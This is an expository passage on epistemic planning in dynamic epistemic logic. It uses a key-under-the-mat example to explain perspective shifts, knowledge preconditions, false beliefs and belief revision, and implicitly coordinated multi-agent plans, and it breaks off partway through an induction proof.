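Bolander and Andersen published the epistemic version of the definition in 2011. They define an epistemic planning problem as a classical one in which the states are epistemic states and the next state is s ⊗ a if a is applicable in s, and undefined otherwise. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal formula is true. Their logic has no operators for actions, so its formulas describe single states and the effects of actions are computed separately. Engesser and colleagues note that their own definition is equivalent to this one. Their logic includes the action operators, so they can write the condition for being a solution as a single formula, which they later modify to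 define stricter kinds of plan.

Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel independently developed a very similar framework in *DEL planning and some tractable cases*, also published in 2011. They call a sequence legal if each event in it is possible when its turn comes, and they define the "absolute" planning problem as finding a legal sequence that leads to the goal. Their events change what agents know or believe, but not physical facts. Their definition therefore doesn't cover Bob's attempt to take the key, which changes who has it, although they point out that the product update can be extended to cover such changes. Bolander and Andersen included physical changes from the start but covered only knowledge, while Löwe and colleagues also allowed false beliefs.

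Löwe and colleagues' absolute problem leaves out who can do what, so they added a function called power, which assigns to each agent the events that the agent can bring about. In their single-agent problem, one agent must be able to perform every step. In their multi-agent problem, an agent fixes only some of the steps, and the plan succeeds only if every permitted way of filling in the others leads to the goal. They describe this as a worst-case scenario. For example, Anne could not rely on Bob to take the key if he could do something else instead. They left for future work the case in which agents anticipate each other's actions.

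### The owner function has no effect on the result

Engesser and colleagues say that the power function inspired their owner function ω. Several agents can have power over the same event, but ω gives each action exactly one owner.

Their definition of a planning task uses ω only to require that if the owner of an action cannot tell two of its events apart, either both events are designated or neither is. Without this rule, a modeller could give an agent an action that always has one particular outcome, even though the agent cannot tell that outcome from another. For example, an agent who tosses a coin into a closed box cannot own the action of tossing heads. The rule allows Bob to own try-take because he can tell its two events apart.

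The condition would also allow Anne to own try-take, because the two events she cannot tell apart, e and f, are both designated. If the modeller changed the owner from Bob to Anne, the planning task would still be well formed and (try-take) would still be a standard sequential plan, because the owner function ω does not appear in ((a₁))…((aₙ))γ. Burigana and Fabiano define an epistemic planning task as an initial state, a set of actions and a goal, with no owner function, and their definition of a plan has the same two conditions.

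The agents' links also have no effect on the test when the preconditions and the goal mention only physical facts, as they do in the key example. Whether an action is applicable then depends only on the facts at the designated worlds and on the designated events. The product update computes the new designated worlds and their facts from the old ones without using any links, so the same is true at every later step, including the check of the goal. If we deleted Bob's link between w and v, Bob would know where the key is in the resulting model, but the test would give the same answer.

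Links do matter when a precondition mentions knowledge. A modeller could change the precondition of event e from m to K_Bob m, so that Bob can take the key only if he knows it is there. The designated world w in s would then satisfy neither e's precondition nor f's, and the plan would fail. But this change misdescribes the physical world, as adding the fact "Anne has told Bob" did in the classical encoding.

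With the original preconditions, world v affects the result only if it is designated, as it is when we evaluate the formula from Bob's point of view.

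## Repeating the test from another agent's perspective

The standard test of (try-take) started from a state whose only designated world is w, where the key is under the mat. Bob cannot start from that state because he does not know that w is the actual world. To repeat the test from his perspective, we keep the same model, action and goal, and change only which worlds are designated.

### Global and local states

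The state s is global because only the actual world is designated. A local state describes the same situation as one agent sees it. Formally, a state is local for agent i if i's links from designated worlds lead only to designated worlds, so any world that i cannot tell apart from a designated world is also designated.

In the key example, s = (M, {w}) is local for Anne, whose only link from w leads back to w. It is not local for Bob, because he has a link from w to v, and v is not designated. The state (M, {w, v}) is local for him.

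The perspective shift turns a state s into agent i's local state, written s^i. It designates every world to which i has a link from a world that was designated before:

(M, W_d)^i = (M, {x | x ∼ᵢ y for some y in W_d})

The worlds, facts and links stay the same. In the key example, s^Anne = s and s^Bob = (M, {w, v}). Repeating the shift for the same agent changes nothing, so (s^Bob)^Bob = s^Bob.

Engesser and colleagues point out that an agent in a planning task has no direct access to the global state and has to plan from its own local state. Anne can use s only because she happens to know which world is the actual one.

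### What is true from an agent's perspective

Perspective shifts and knowledge are connected by a simple rule:

s^i ⊨ φ if and only if s ⊨ K_i φ

The left side means that φ is true at every world that i has a link to from a designated world of s. The right side means that "i knows φ" is true at every designated world of s. By the definition of knowledge, these are the same condition. The rule also holds for formulas that contain action operators, because they too are true in a state exactly when they are true at every designated world.

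If s is local for i, then s^i = s, and a formula is true in s exactly when i knows it. In a global state, a formula can be true without i knowing it. In Burigana and Fabiano's blocks scenario, for instance, the left-hand agent knows where the hidden block is, but the right-hand agent does not know this. The formula "the left-hand agent knows where the hidden block is" is therefore true in the global state but not in the right-hand agent's local state, which also designates the arrangement with the block in the middle column.

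Perspective shifts can be nested. The state (s^i)^j represents what i can work out about j's perspective, and applying the rule twice shows that a formula φ is true there exactly when K_i K_j φ is true in s. In the key example, s^Anne is the same as s, so (s^Anne)^Bob is the same as s^Bob.

The order of the shifts matters. In the blocks example, the left-hand agent sees the block in the left column, so its local state designates only that arrangement. Shifting from there to the right-hand agent adds the middle column. If we start with the right-hand agent instead, its local state designates the left and middle columns. Shifting from there to the left-hand agent adds the right column, because an agent who does not see the block on the left cannot tell whether it is in the middle or right column. The left-hand agent therefore knows that the right-hand agent knows the block is not in the right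 column. The left-hand agent also knows the block is not there, but the right-hand agent does not know that the left-hand agent knows this.

### The same sequence, tested three times

The task is still for Bob to have the key, and the sequence is still (try-take). The table gives the result from each of the three starting states.

| Starting state | Designated at the start | Designated afterwards | Does Bob have the key there? | Result |
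|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (outside observer) | w | (w, e) | Yes | Passes |
| s^Anne | w | (w, e) | Yes | Passes |
| s^Bob | w and v | (w, e) and (v, f) | Only in (w, e) | Fails |

The action is applicable in all three states. From Bob's perspective this is because w satisfies the precondition of event e, in which he finds the key, and v satisfies the precondition of event f, in which he finds nothing. The product update also produces the same two worlds each time. But v is designated in s^Bob, so (v, f) is designated after the update. The test fails only because Bob does not have the key in (v, f).

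By the rule above, the failure means that K_Bob((try-take))h is false in s, so Bob does not know that his attempt will get him the key. Anne can work this out in advance, because (s^Anne)^Bob is the same state as s^Bob. Engesser and colleagues conclude that she cannot expect Bob to carry out the step, even though the test passes from her own perspective.

Bob may still try a plan that fails the test, and it may succeed. Bolander distinguishes strong solutions, which are guaranteed to succeed in every situation the planning agent considers possible, from weak ones, which may succeed. The standard test checks for strong solutions, and for Bob, lifting the mat is only a weak one.

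### Would it work, and who knows that it would?

The test from the global state shows whether the sequence would succeed. The test from Anne's local state shows whether the planner knows that it would, and the test from Bob's shows whether the agent who has to act knows. Small changes to the key story give other combinations of results. In all but the last row, the key is in fact under the mat.

| Situation | Would Bob's attempt succeed? | Does Anne know? | Does Bob know? |
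|---|---|---|---|
| Anne put the key there, and Bob has not heard | Yes | Yes | No |
| A neighbour was meant to put it there, and neither Anne nor Bob has heard | Yes | No | No |
| A neighbour was meant to put it there, and only Bob saw it happen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anne put the key there and told Bob | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is no key under the mat | No | No | No |

Here, agents can know only what is true, so a "yes" in either of the last two columns requires a "yes" in the column before them. The answers are otherwise independent. A planner who knows that a sequence will succeed cannot infer from this whether the actor knows it, and in the third row the actor is better informed than the planner.

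### Plan time and run time

Before Bob lifts the mat, his local state has two designated worlds with a link between them. After the attempt, it still has two designated worlds, (w, e) and (v, f), but the link is gone. While planning, Bob cannot tell which of the two he will end up in, but he will know once he has looked.

Bolander calls these two kinds of uncertainty run-time and plan-time uncertainty. If an agent has a link between two designated worlds of its local state, it will be unable to tell them apart even when it carries out the plan. If it has no link between them, it is uncertain only while planning.

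The father who does not know which of two post offices has the birthday present goes to both. When he arrives at the first, he still cannot tell which of his two possible worlds is the actual one, but he can after trying to pick up the present there. A description of the physical facts alone would omit this change in his knowledge. If the present is at the second post office and he tries the first and then goes home, he and the present are where they were at the start, but he now knows where to go.

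After the attempt from s^Bob, the formula K_Bob h ∨ K_Bob ¬h is true, because Bob will know whether he has the key. The goal h is not true, because the standard test takes place at plan time and so must cover both outcomes. At that point, Bob can be certain that he will find out whether he has the key, but not that he will succeed in getting it.

### One sequence for every designated world

A formula has to be true at every designated world, so a sequence passes from a state with several designated worlds only if it also passes from each of those worlds alone. The agent has to find one fixed list of actions that works in all of them.

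Planning researchers knew this problem as conformant planning before they connected it with epistemic logic. Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, define a conformant plan as a sequence of actions that is a classical plan from every possible initial state. Their definition assumes that actions are deterministic. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) uses a broader definition, in which the sequence must also succeed whichever uncertain effects occur. The epistemic test covers uncertain effects too, because the updated state contains a designated world for every designated event that can happen.

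Burigana and Fabiano describe the translation in general. They place the possible initial states side by side in one model and keep each state's designated worlds designated. A sequence of actions solves the resulting epistemic task exactly when it solves the conformant one.

In an example from Bolander and Andersen, an agent wants a closed box to be empty but does not know whether it is full or empty. The emptying action is possible if the box is open or already empty. Emptying the box straight away fails the test because the box is full and closed in one of the two designated worlds. Opening the box and then emptying it passes because the box ends up empty in both worlds. The agent sees what is inside when it opens the box, but it carries out the same two actions in either case.

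The father's task also has a conformant solution, in which he goes to the first post office, tries to pick up the present, goes to the second, tries again, goes home and wraps it. After the second attempt he has the present in both designated worlds, so he already knows at plan time that he will have it by then. If the present was at the first post office, the trip to the second is wasted, and four actions would have been enough instead of six.

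Bolander remarks that the plain action of picking up the present could replace the second attempt, since the father will know that the present is at the second post office if it was not at the first. This is right for a plan that lets him go home early, but not for the fixed sequence. In one of the designated worlds, he already has the present when he reaches the second post office, so the plain action is not applicable by Bolander's definition.

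When try-take is the only action, Bob has no conformant plan, because in world v there is no key for him to find. If he knew that the key was under either the mat or a flowerpot, and could try both places, then doing so in sequence would pass the test from his perspective. He could get in without a phone call, though he would not know where the key was until he found it.

### A key that Anne places unseen

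In the tests so far, Bob lacked information at the start. The following derivation applies the definitions of Engesser and colleagues to a case in which he starts with full information and becomes ignorant during the plan.

The initial state t has a single world u, in which Anne has the key, so it is common knowledge that she has it. The sequence is (place, try-take), and the goal is again for Bob to have the key. In the action "place", described earlier, Bob cannot tell event p, where Anne puts the key under the mat, from event k, where she keeps it. Only p is designated.

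| Stage | Worlds in the model | Designated | Links between different worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | u: Anne has the key | u | None |
| After place | (u, p): the key is under the mat; (u, k): Anne has the key | (u, p) | Bob's |
| After try-take | ((u, p), e): Bob has the key; ((u, k), f): Anne has the key | ((u, p), e) | None |

Each action is applicable when its turn comes, and Bob has the key in the only designated world at the end. The formula ((place))((try-take))h is therefore true at u. Every chain of links from u leads back to u, so the formula is also common knowledge in t. Anne and Bob both know at the start that the sequence would succeed, and each knows that the other knows.

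When Bob's turn comes, Anne has placed the key and the actual world is (u, p). Bob's local state also designates (u, k), because he has a link to it. If he tries to take the key in (u, k), event f happens and he finds nothing. The test of (try-take) therefore fails from his local state for the same reason as before: one designated world leads to an outcome in which he does not have the key.

Bob knew at the start that if Anne placed the key and he then lifted the mat, he would have the key. He still knows this, but now, standing at the door, he also needs to know that Anne has placed the key, and he has observed nothing that shows she has. The formula ((place))((try-take))h describes the outcome given that the key has been placed, which Bob cannot assume.

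Passing the check at the start is therefore not sufficient, even if the sequence passes from every agent's perspective. It is not necessary either. In the earlier state s, the key is under the mat and Bob does not know it. The sequence in which Anne phones him before he tries fails the check from his perspective, because the call requires the key to be there and so is not applicable in world v. Yet after the call, he knows that his attempt will succeed.

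Whether the sequence passes for Bob at the start depends on whether we shift the actions as well as the initial state. Engesser and colleagues shift only the initial state to get Bob's version of a planning task. This shift doesn't change t, so the sequence passes. Bolander also shifts the actions, by designating every event that the agent cannot tell apart from a designated one. Both p and k are then designated in Bob's version of "place", so the world (u, k) is designated after the first step, and the sequence fails in Bob's task from the beginning.

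Bolander and Andersen had already used both versions of an action in their model of the Sally-Ann test. For the child who watches Ann move the marble, they designate only the event of moving it. For Sally, who is out of the room, they also designate the event in which the marble stays put.

Shifting the actions shows more accurately what Bob will be able to observe, but it does not help Anne if she uses only her own version of the task. She can tell p from k, so her version of "place" designates p alone. Both events of try-take were already designated, so that action is the same for everyone. The sequence therefore passes the test in her task under either definition.

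She could nevertheless foresee the difficulty from the initial state and the descriptions of the actions. The formula ((place))¬K_Bob((try-take))h is also true at the only world of t, so it is common knowledge in t that after she has placed the key, Bob will not know whether his attempt will succeed. The standard test does not check what Bob knows when his turn comes.

### When the standard test is enough

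Both failures come from a state or an action that is not local for the agent who has to act. In the original example, the state s is not local for Bob. In the second example, the initial state is local for everyone, but "place" is not local for Bob, because he has a link from its designated event p to the non-designated event k.

Neither problem can arise if the initial state and all the actions in a sequence are local for every agent. Bolander and Andersen note that applying an agent's local action to that agent's local state produces another local state for that agent. Every state the sequence passes through is therefore local for all the agents, and a formula is true in such a state exactly when every agent knows it. So if the sequence passes the standard test, then before every step the agent who acts next knows that the action is applicable and that the remaining steps will lead to the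 goal.

The most natural case is a group whose members share the same information throughout, because they start with the same knowledge and observe the same things. They have the same links between worlds and between events, so they share one local state and the test gives the same result for all of them. The test has to start from this shared local state. For example, when neither Anne nor Bob has heard whether the neighbour left the key, (try-take) passes the test from the global state, but neither of them knows that it will work. The classical setting, in which everyone can see everything, is the special case with one world and one event per action.

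Agents with the same knowledge can still fail to agree on who will act. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) describes two agents who can see everything and can each reach the joint goal with a single action. Each adopts the plan in which the other acts. Both plans are correct, and both agents know this, but neither acts. To rule this out, the agents also need to follow the same plan.

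Bolander and colleagues give the example of two robots that block each other's way. One has to move into a side cell, let the other pass, and then go to its own target. An outside observer acting as a central planner could work out these moves and send them to the robots. If the robots do as they are told, only the observer needs to know that the sequence will succeed, and the test from the observer's perspective determines whether it will.

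*Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) studies both arrangements. In one, an all-knowing controller chooses the actions, possibly against an opposing environment, and the agents only watch and update their knowledge. Ordinary epistemic planning is the case in which the environment does nothing. In the other, the agents choose their own actions based only on what they know.

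Maubert and colleagues prove that, when a controller chooses the actions, a procedure can always determine whether the controller can reach the goal, provided the actions' preconditions and effects concern only physical facts, as in the key story. When the agents choose for themselves, no such procedure exists in general, even for a team of two. Maubert and colleagues do find one for special cases, such as when all actions are public or when the cooperating agents can be ranked so that each knows at least as much as the next.

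## Identifying what knowledge the acting agent lacks

When a sequence would work but the agent whose turn it is has no reason to carry out the next step, the planner has to find out what that agent does not know. The place to look is the state in which the step's turn comes. Let i be the owner of the next action a, and let φ be what the action should bring about, such as the goal. Agent i is in a position to act if K_i((a))φ is true there. The formula ((a))φ combines ⟨a⟩⊤ and [a]φ, and an agent knows a combination of two statements exactly when it knows both of them, so

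K_i((a))φ if and only if K_i⟨a⟩⊤ and K_i[a]φ

The agent must know that the action is applicable, and also that every possible outcome leads to φ.

### The actor does not know that the action is applicable

Bob can always attempt to take the key, so he knows that try-take is applicable, but he does not know that he will have the key afterwards. The strict action "take key" consists only of the event e, which requires the key to be under the mat. Bob knows that this action would give him the key, but he does not know that it is applicable.

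| Action | Does Bob know that it is applicable? | Does Bob know that every outcome gives him the key? |
|---|---|---|
| take key | No | Yes |
| try-take | Yes | No |

The answer for the strict action is "yes" because the action has no outcome in world v, and so none in which Bob ends up without the key. Bob knows that he would have the key if he could take it, but he does not know that he can take it. The formula ⟨take⟩⊤ ∧ ¬K_Bob⟨take⟩⊤ expresses that Bob can take the key but does not know that he can, and it is true in the global state s.

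A program that checks only the result of the product update would miss the problem. Starting from Bob's local state, the update drops v because v does not satisfy the precondition of e. The only remaining world is (w, e), where Bob has the key, so the goal appears certain.

In execution, this failure means that an agent that performs only actions it knows to be applicable never starts. Engesser and colleagues require their policies to follow this restriction, which they call "knowledge of preconditions". With try-take, Bob can at least lift the mat on a hunch. The strict version suits actions that an agent must not begin in the wrong situation, such as a command that makes a robot's controller halt if there is nothing to grip.

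A test can fail at a different step from the one where the agent lacks knowledge. Suppose we test the sequence (try-take, open door) from Bob's local state. The attempt to take the key is applicable, but opening the door is not, because Bob has no key in one of the designated worlds. A program that reports the first inapplicable action would identify opening the door as the problem. But once Bob has looked under the mat, he will know whether he can open the door. His missing knowledge is the key's location, which he needs one step earlier.

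### The actor knows that some action would work, but not which

*Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1980) uses the example of a locked safe. Anyone of normal abilities can turn the dial to the right numbers, and the safe will then open. But someone who does not know the combination cannot open the safe this way, even though they know that dialling the combination would work.

In the notation used here, there is one action dial_c for each combination c. In every world the agent considers possible, one of these actions opens the safe, but it is a different one in different worlds. The two formulas below differ only in the order of "knows" and "some":

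- K_i(((dial_1))open ∨ ((dial_2))open ∨ …) is true. The agent knows that some combination will open the safe.
- K_i((dial_1))open ∨ K_i((dial_2))open ∨ … is false. There is no combination of which the agent knows that it will open the safe.

The second formula implies the first, because if one action works in every world the agent considers possible, then each of those worlds has an action that works. The converse fails, as the safe example shows. The two formulas differ in the same way as knowing that some plan works and knowing of a particular plan that it works, and an agent needs the latter to act.

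The same distinction applies when a failed attempt does little harm. Suppose Anne has put the key in box 3, one of five boxes by the door. Bob knows she put it in one of the boxes, but not which one. His local state has five designated worlds, one for each box. He has five actions, open_1 to open_5. Opening a box gives him the key if it is there, and otherwise changes only what he knows.

The one-step sequence (open_3) passes the standard test from the global state but fails it from Bob's local state, since he would have the key in only one of the five designated worlds. The shortest sequence that Bob can verify himself takes five steps, one to open each box, because any sequence that leaves out a box fails in the world where the key is in that box.

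That sequence has one step for each box Bob thinks might hold the key. If he learned that boxes 1 and 2 were empty, three steps would be enough, and if Anne told him the right box, one would. The length also depends on the goal. If Bob only had to find out where the key is, four boxes would be enough, because if all four were empty, he would know it was in the fifth.

The table compares three situations in which a single action would get Bob the key.

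| Situation | Does some action work? | Does Bob know that some action works? | Is there an action that Bob knows will work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is under the mat, and Bob has not heard | Yes | No | No |
| The key is in box 3, and Bob knows only that it is in one of the five | Yes | Yes | No |
| The key is in box 3, and Anne has told Bob so | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, Bob does not know that any particular action will work, but he knows that opening all five boxes in sequence will. He can carry out that sequence, and the only drawback is that he may waste up to four steps. A policy that lets him stop when he finds the key would save him the remaining steps.

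An agent cannot always try everything. If the five actions were strict, so that Bob could open a box only if the key was in it, none of them would be applicable in all five worlds, and no sequence would count as a plan from his perspective. A safe whose combination is three numbers from 0 to 99 has a million possible combinations. Dialling them all would be a plan in the formal sense, unless the safe locks the agent out after three wrong attempts. The agent then knows that some action would work, but there is no sequence that it knows will work.

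### Knowledge preconditions, from the safe to logics of knowing how

According to Moore, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were the first AI researchers to notice that some actions have knowledge preconditions, which are things an agent must know to use the action. In their 1969 paper, they introduced a function for a person's idea of a safe's combination. Anyone can dial their own idea of the combination, and if that idea is correct, the safe opens.

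Moore objects that, by McCarthy and Hayes's reasoning, anyone who can work a dial can open a safe, even without knowing the combination. If the combination is 11L-22R-33L, they can dial those numbers, and doing so would open the safe. A planner makes the same mistake when it uses the standard test to predict what an agent will do.

Moore rejects adding "the agent knows the combination" to the preconditions of dialling, because this approach would require a separate rule for every action. Phoning someone requires knowing their number, and pushing a block to a place requires knowing where the place is. Even a robot that can move any block cannot comply if someone tells it to put their favourite block back in its original position. Moore traces all these cases to the single requirement that the agent must know what action to take.

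Moore makes this precise with possible worlds. The description "dial the combination of the safe" refers to different actions in different worlds, while "dial 11L-22R-33L" refers to the same action in all of them. An agent knows what action a description refers to if it can match the description with one that refers to the same action in every world. By his definition, an agent can achieve a goal by a simple action if it knows what action the description refers to and that performing it will achieve the goal.

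This keeps the agent's knowledge out of the description of the physical action. The earlier attempt to repair the key story mixed the two by letting Bob take the key only if he knew where it was. Moore treats skills, however, as physical preconditions, because someone may know all about piano technique and still be unable to play.

For a sequence of actions, Moore requires that the agent know what to do first and know that after each step it will know what to do next, so it can start without knowing every step. Someone who has the combination on a piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling. For a conditional plan, the agent must know whether the condition is true when it reaches that point.

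Moore later judged his separate rule for conditional plans somewhat ad hoc. In *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985), he replaced it by treating a complex plan as a description of a sequence of actions. The agent can carry out the plan if it knows which sequence the plan describes. "If the key is under the mat, take it; otherwise, phone Anne" describes one sequence if the key is there and another if it is not, so this condition already requires Bob to know whether the key is there.

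The theory assumes that agents draw every logical conclusion from what they know, a simplification that Moore compares to ignoring friction in physics. The formulas in this section make the same assumption, so they can show that an agent lacks information, but not that it has failed to work something out.

Morgenstern (1987), in *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans*, extended Moore's approach to plans in which an agent asks others for information. Ernest Davis gave separate accounts of what a clever executor and a simple one each need to execute a plan. The difference matters to Anne, who counts on Bob to work out that he should lift the mat once he knows where the key is. Singh points out that Moore and others in this line of work studied the knowledge required to execute plans, not know-how itself.

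Later logics treat know-how as a notion of its own. *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) describes two traditions. In the planning-based tradition, an agent knows how to achieve φ if there is a plan made of its own actions that it knows can be executed, will terminate and will guarantee φ. The agent must know that a particular plan works, not just that some plan does, as the safe example requires. In the other tradition, a group knows how to achieve φ if it has a joint action that it knows will bring about φ in one step, whatever everyone else does.

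Liu and Wang combine the two and allow the knowledge to be spread across a group. In their example, a patient has two health problems. One doctor is sure of the first problem but not the second, and the right treatment for the first depends on whether the patient also has the second. The other doctor is in the reverse position. Neither knows how to cure even the problem they are sure of, because no single treatment works in both situations that doctor considers possible. If they pool what they know, only one situation remains, and a pair of treatments cures both problems.

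Under Liu and Wang's definition, the group already has this know-how before either doctor tells the other anything. Anne and Bob are in a similar position when the key is under the mat. Together they have all the information they need, but Bob, who has to act, does not have it. From this kind of know-how, a planner can conclude that the missing knowledge exists somewhere in the group, but not that anyone will act on it.

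### The actor has a false belief

Suppose Bob watches Anne put the key under the mat and then goes for a walk. While he is away, a neighbour moves the key to a flowerpot. Bob comes back and lifts the mat, certain that the key is there, but finds nothing. He considered only one possibility, which was wrong, whereas in the original story he hesitated between two.

The model of knowledge used so far cannot represent Bob's mistake. Its equivalence relations link every world to itself, so whatever Bob knows is true at the actual world. To represent his mistake, we have to drop the requirement that the actual world is among those he considers possible.

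Models of belief commonly use weaker conditions than models of knowledge. An agent must consider at least one world possible, so that its beliefs do not contradict each other, and it must be right about its own beliefs. The logic with these properties is called KD45. The formula B_i φ, "agent i believes φ", is true at a world if φ is true at every world that i considers possible from there.

In the example, let x be the actual world, where the key is in the flowerpot, and let y be a world where it is under the mat. At x, Bob considers only y possible, and at y he also considers only y possible. The perspective shift now moves from x to y and leaves the actual world behind. From Bob's perspective (try-take) passes the test, because he finds the key in y. From the global state it fails. The formula that detects the failure is

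B_Bob((try-take))h ∧ ¬((try-take))h

Here the actor is sure that the sequence works but it fails, whereas in the original story it worked without the actor knowing. An actor cannot know that a failing sequence works, since K_i((a))φ implies ((a))φ. If we replace knowledge by belief throughout, a sequence can fail even though every actor believes it will work. Moore (1985) requires knowledge because believing that an action will achieve a goal does not make an agent able to achieve it.

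Bob cannot detect the problem before he lifts the mat. In KD45 an agent believes that its beliefs are correct, so Bob can never believe the formula above. The neighbour who moved the key can detect the problem if they know what Bob believes.

Discovering his mistake leaves Bob with no world he considers possible. When he lifts the mat in x, event f takes place, in which he finds nothing. To compute what he then considers possible, the product update pairs each world he considered possible with each event he cannot tell from f. The only such pair is (y, f), and the update removes it because f can occur only if there is no key under the mat, while in y there is one. An agent believes whatever is true in every world he considers possible, so Bob now believes everything, including contradictions. He even believes that every action will get him the key, so a planner could no longer use the model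 to predict what he will do.

*Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin, 2024) avoids the collapse by recording each agent's attitude to a fact directly. The attitude depends on whether the agent has a true belief about the fact and whether the agent has a "mere" belief about it, meaning a belief that does not amount to knowledge. For the fact "the key is under the mat", this approach gives the following history for Bob.

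| Moment | True belief? | Mere belief? | Bob's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob watches Anne put the key under the mat | Yes | No | He observes the fact, and so knows it |
| Bob goes for a walk | Yes | Yes | Lucky belief |
| The neighbour moves the key | No | Yes | False belief |
| Bob lifts the mat | Yes | No | He observes that the key is not there |

An agent who has never seen or heard anything about the key has neither a true nor a mere belief. When a fact changes unobserved, the agent keeps its belief about it, so a belief that was true by luck becomes false, and a false one becomes true by luck. When the agent starts to observe the fact, its belief becomes knowledge. The last row therefore leads to a consistent state, and planning in this system is no harder in the worst case than classical planning.

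The system's simplicity limits what it can represent. The only actions that change beliefs without changing the physical world are starting and ceasing to observe, so it cannot model phone calls. Agents never forget anything, and their beliefs about beliefs go only two levels deep. The system also cannot represent a case where Anne sees that Bob is not looking but does not know what he believes, because when she sees that he is not looking, she also learns whether his belief is lucky, false or absent.

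Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the full possible-worlds model and ask how it should change when one agent comes to believe something new. They note that there is no established theory of this. For a single agent, the well-known AGM postulates, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, give conditions that any reasonable revision should meet. For example, the agent must end up believing the new information, and its beliefs must be consistent unless the information itself is contradictory.

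Thielscher and Son adapt these conditions to models of several agents. If the new information is compatible with what the agent believes, they copy the model and remove the agent's links to worlds that conflict with the information from the copy. The agent's beliefs now come from the copy and everyone else's from the original, so what the others believe about the world does not change. If none of the worlds the agent considers possible fits the information, as when Bob finds the mat empty, this method leaves the agent with contradictory beliefs, so the agent's beliefs must be revised instead.

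Thielscher and Son show that one simple revision method satisfies all of their adapted AGM postulates. But a plan usually contains several steps, so an agent may have to revise its beliefs repeatedly. The simple method satisfies all but one of a further set of postulates for repeated revision. Thielscher and Son also build a more sophisticated method from event models and discuss the difficulties of satisfying the whole set. A planner that has to predict what Bob will do after he finds the mat empty must therefore still choose a revision method, and its prediction may depend on the choice.

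### The goal is reached, but others do not know it

The last gap is that an agent may not know the goal has been reached, and so may keep acting. Take again the case in which neither Anne nor Bob has heard whether the neighbour put the key under the mat. Bob lifts the mat and finds the key, which achieves the goal, but Anne knows only that Bob knows whether he has the key. If she can drive back with a spare, she knows that doing so will ensure he has one, so she may make a long trip for nothing. This gap exists when γ ∧ ¬K_i γ holds, where γ is the goal and i is the agent who may go on acting.

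Moore's definition covers this case with an action called Nil, which consists of doing nothing. An agent can achieve a goal by Nil only if it knows that the goal is already true. A planner needs this condition to recognise that there is nothing left to do. Under the standard definition, the empty sequence is a plan as soon as the goal γ is true, whether or not anyone knows it. The two conditions agree when an agent tests the empty sequence from its own local state, because γ is true there exactly when the agent knows γ.

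Engesser and colleagues (2017) give an example in which three agents have to get a letter to the right person. Agent 1 has the letter and knows whether it is for agent 2 or agent 3, but can hand it only to agent 2, who can pass it on to agent 3. Whoever receives the letter can read the name on the envelope. If the letter is for agent 2, the first handover achieves the goal, and agents 1 and 2 both know this. Agent 3 has seen the handover but not the name, so it does not know whether to expect the letter. This does no harm because agent 3 can do nothing without the letter.

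Harm becomes possible when a further action can undo the goal. Suppose Anne and Bob both want the hall lamp on. Each has a switch that toggles it, and Bob's is upstairs, where he cannot see the lamp. Anne presses hers and the lamp goes on. If Bob cannot tell whether she has pressed it, he does not know whether the goal has been reached or whether pressing his own switch would reach it. If he wrongly believes she has not, he presses his switch and turns the lamp off, thinking he has turned it on.

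Unlike the other gaps, the standard test can detect this one if we change the goal, since goals may mention knowledge. In the neighbour example, the sequence (try-take) passes the test from the global state when the goal is h, that Bob has the key. It fails when the goal is h ∧ K_Anne h, that Bob has the key and Anne knows it, because after Bob's attempt Anne still considers it possible that he found nothing.

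## Building a sequence in which each actor knows what to do

The formula K_i((a))φ tests whether one agent is in a position to take one step. A plan for several agents needs a condition on the whole sequence that includes this test at every step. Engesser and colleagues derive such a condition from two requirements and call a sequence that meets it an implicitly coordinated plan. The coordination is implicit because the agents never agree on a plan. Each works out its own part from what it knows and what it sees the others do.

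### Two requirements and the formula they determine

Let Y(a₁, …, aₙ) be the formula that is true in a state exactly when the sequence is an implicitly coordinated plan from that state. The first requirement concerns the empty sequence. Nobody has to act, so it counts as a plan exactly when the goal is already true:

Y() = γ

The second requirement covers every longer sequence. The owner of the first action must know that this action is applicable and that it leads to a state where the rest of the sequence is again an implicitly coordinated plan:

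Y(a₁, …, aₙ) = K_ω(a₁)((a₁)) Y(a₂, …, aₙ)

For a single action, the two requirements together give K_ω(a₁)((a₁))γ. For two actions they give K_ω(a₁)((a₁))K_ω(a₂)((a₂))γ. Each use of the second requirement takes one action off the front of the sequence, and the first requirement settles what is left at the end, so there is no freedom in how to write the formula. The two kinds of plan compare as follows:

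- A standard sequential plan satisfies s₀ ⊨ ((a₁))((a₂))…((aₙ))γ.
- An implicitly coordinated plan satisfies s₀ ⊨ K_ω(a₁)((a₁))K_ω(a₂)((a₂))…K_ω(aₙ)((aₙ))γ.

The only addition is a knowledge operator in front of each action, which makes the owner function ω matter. In the key example, the sequence (try-take) is not an implicitly coordinated plan with Bob as the owner of try-take, but it would be if Anne were the owner, because she knows that the key is under the mat.

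The knowledge operators are nested, so each owner must know that the next owner will know. Suppose Bob saw Anne put the key under the mat, but Anne cannot tell whether he was looking. K_Bob((try-take))h is then true in the global state, and (try-take) is an implicitly coordinated plan for an observer who knows everything. The formula is false in Anne's local state, because in one of the worlds she considers possible Bob saw nothing. Engesser and colleagues therefore also define an implicitly coordinated plan for agent i, which is a plan whose formula is true in i's local state. (try-take) is not such a plan for Anne, so she will phone Bob to tell him something he already knows.

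The owner of the first action never has this difficulty. An agent that knows something also knows that it knows it, so any implicitly coordinated plan is also an implicitly coordinated plan for the owner of its first action.

### Every implicitly coordinated plan is a standard plan

The proof is by induction on the number of actions, for any starting state s. With no actions, both definitions require only that γ be true in s. Now assume the claim holds for all sequences of n − 1 actions from all states, and let (a₁, …, aₙ) be an implicitly coordinated plan from s.

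1. By definition, K_ω(a₁)((a₁))Y(a₂, …, aₙ) is true in s.
2. Every agent has a link from each world to itself, so whatever an agent knows at a designated world is true there. Therefore ((a₁))Y(a₂, …, aₙ) is also true in s.
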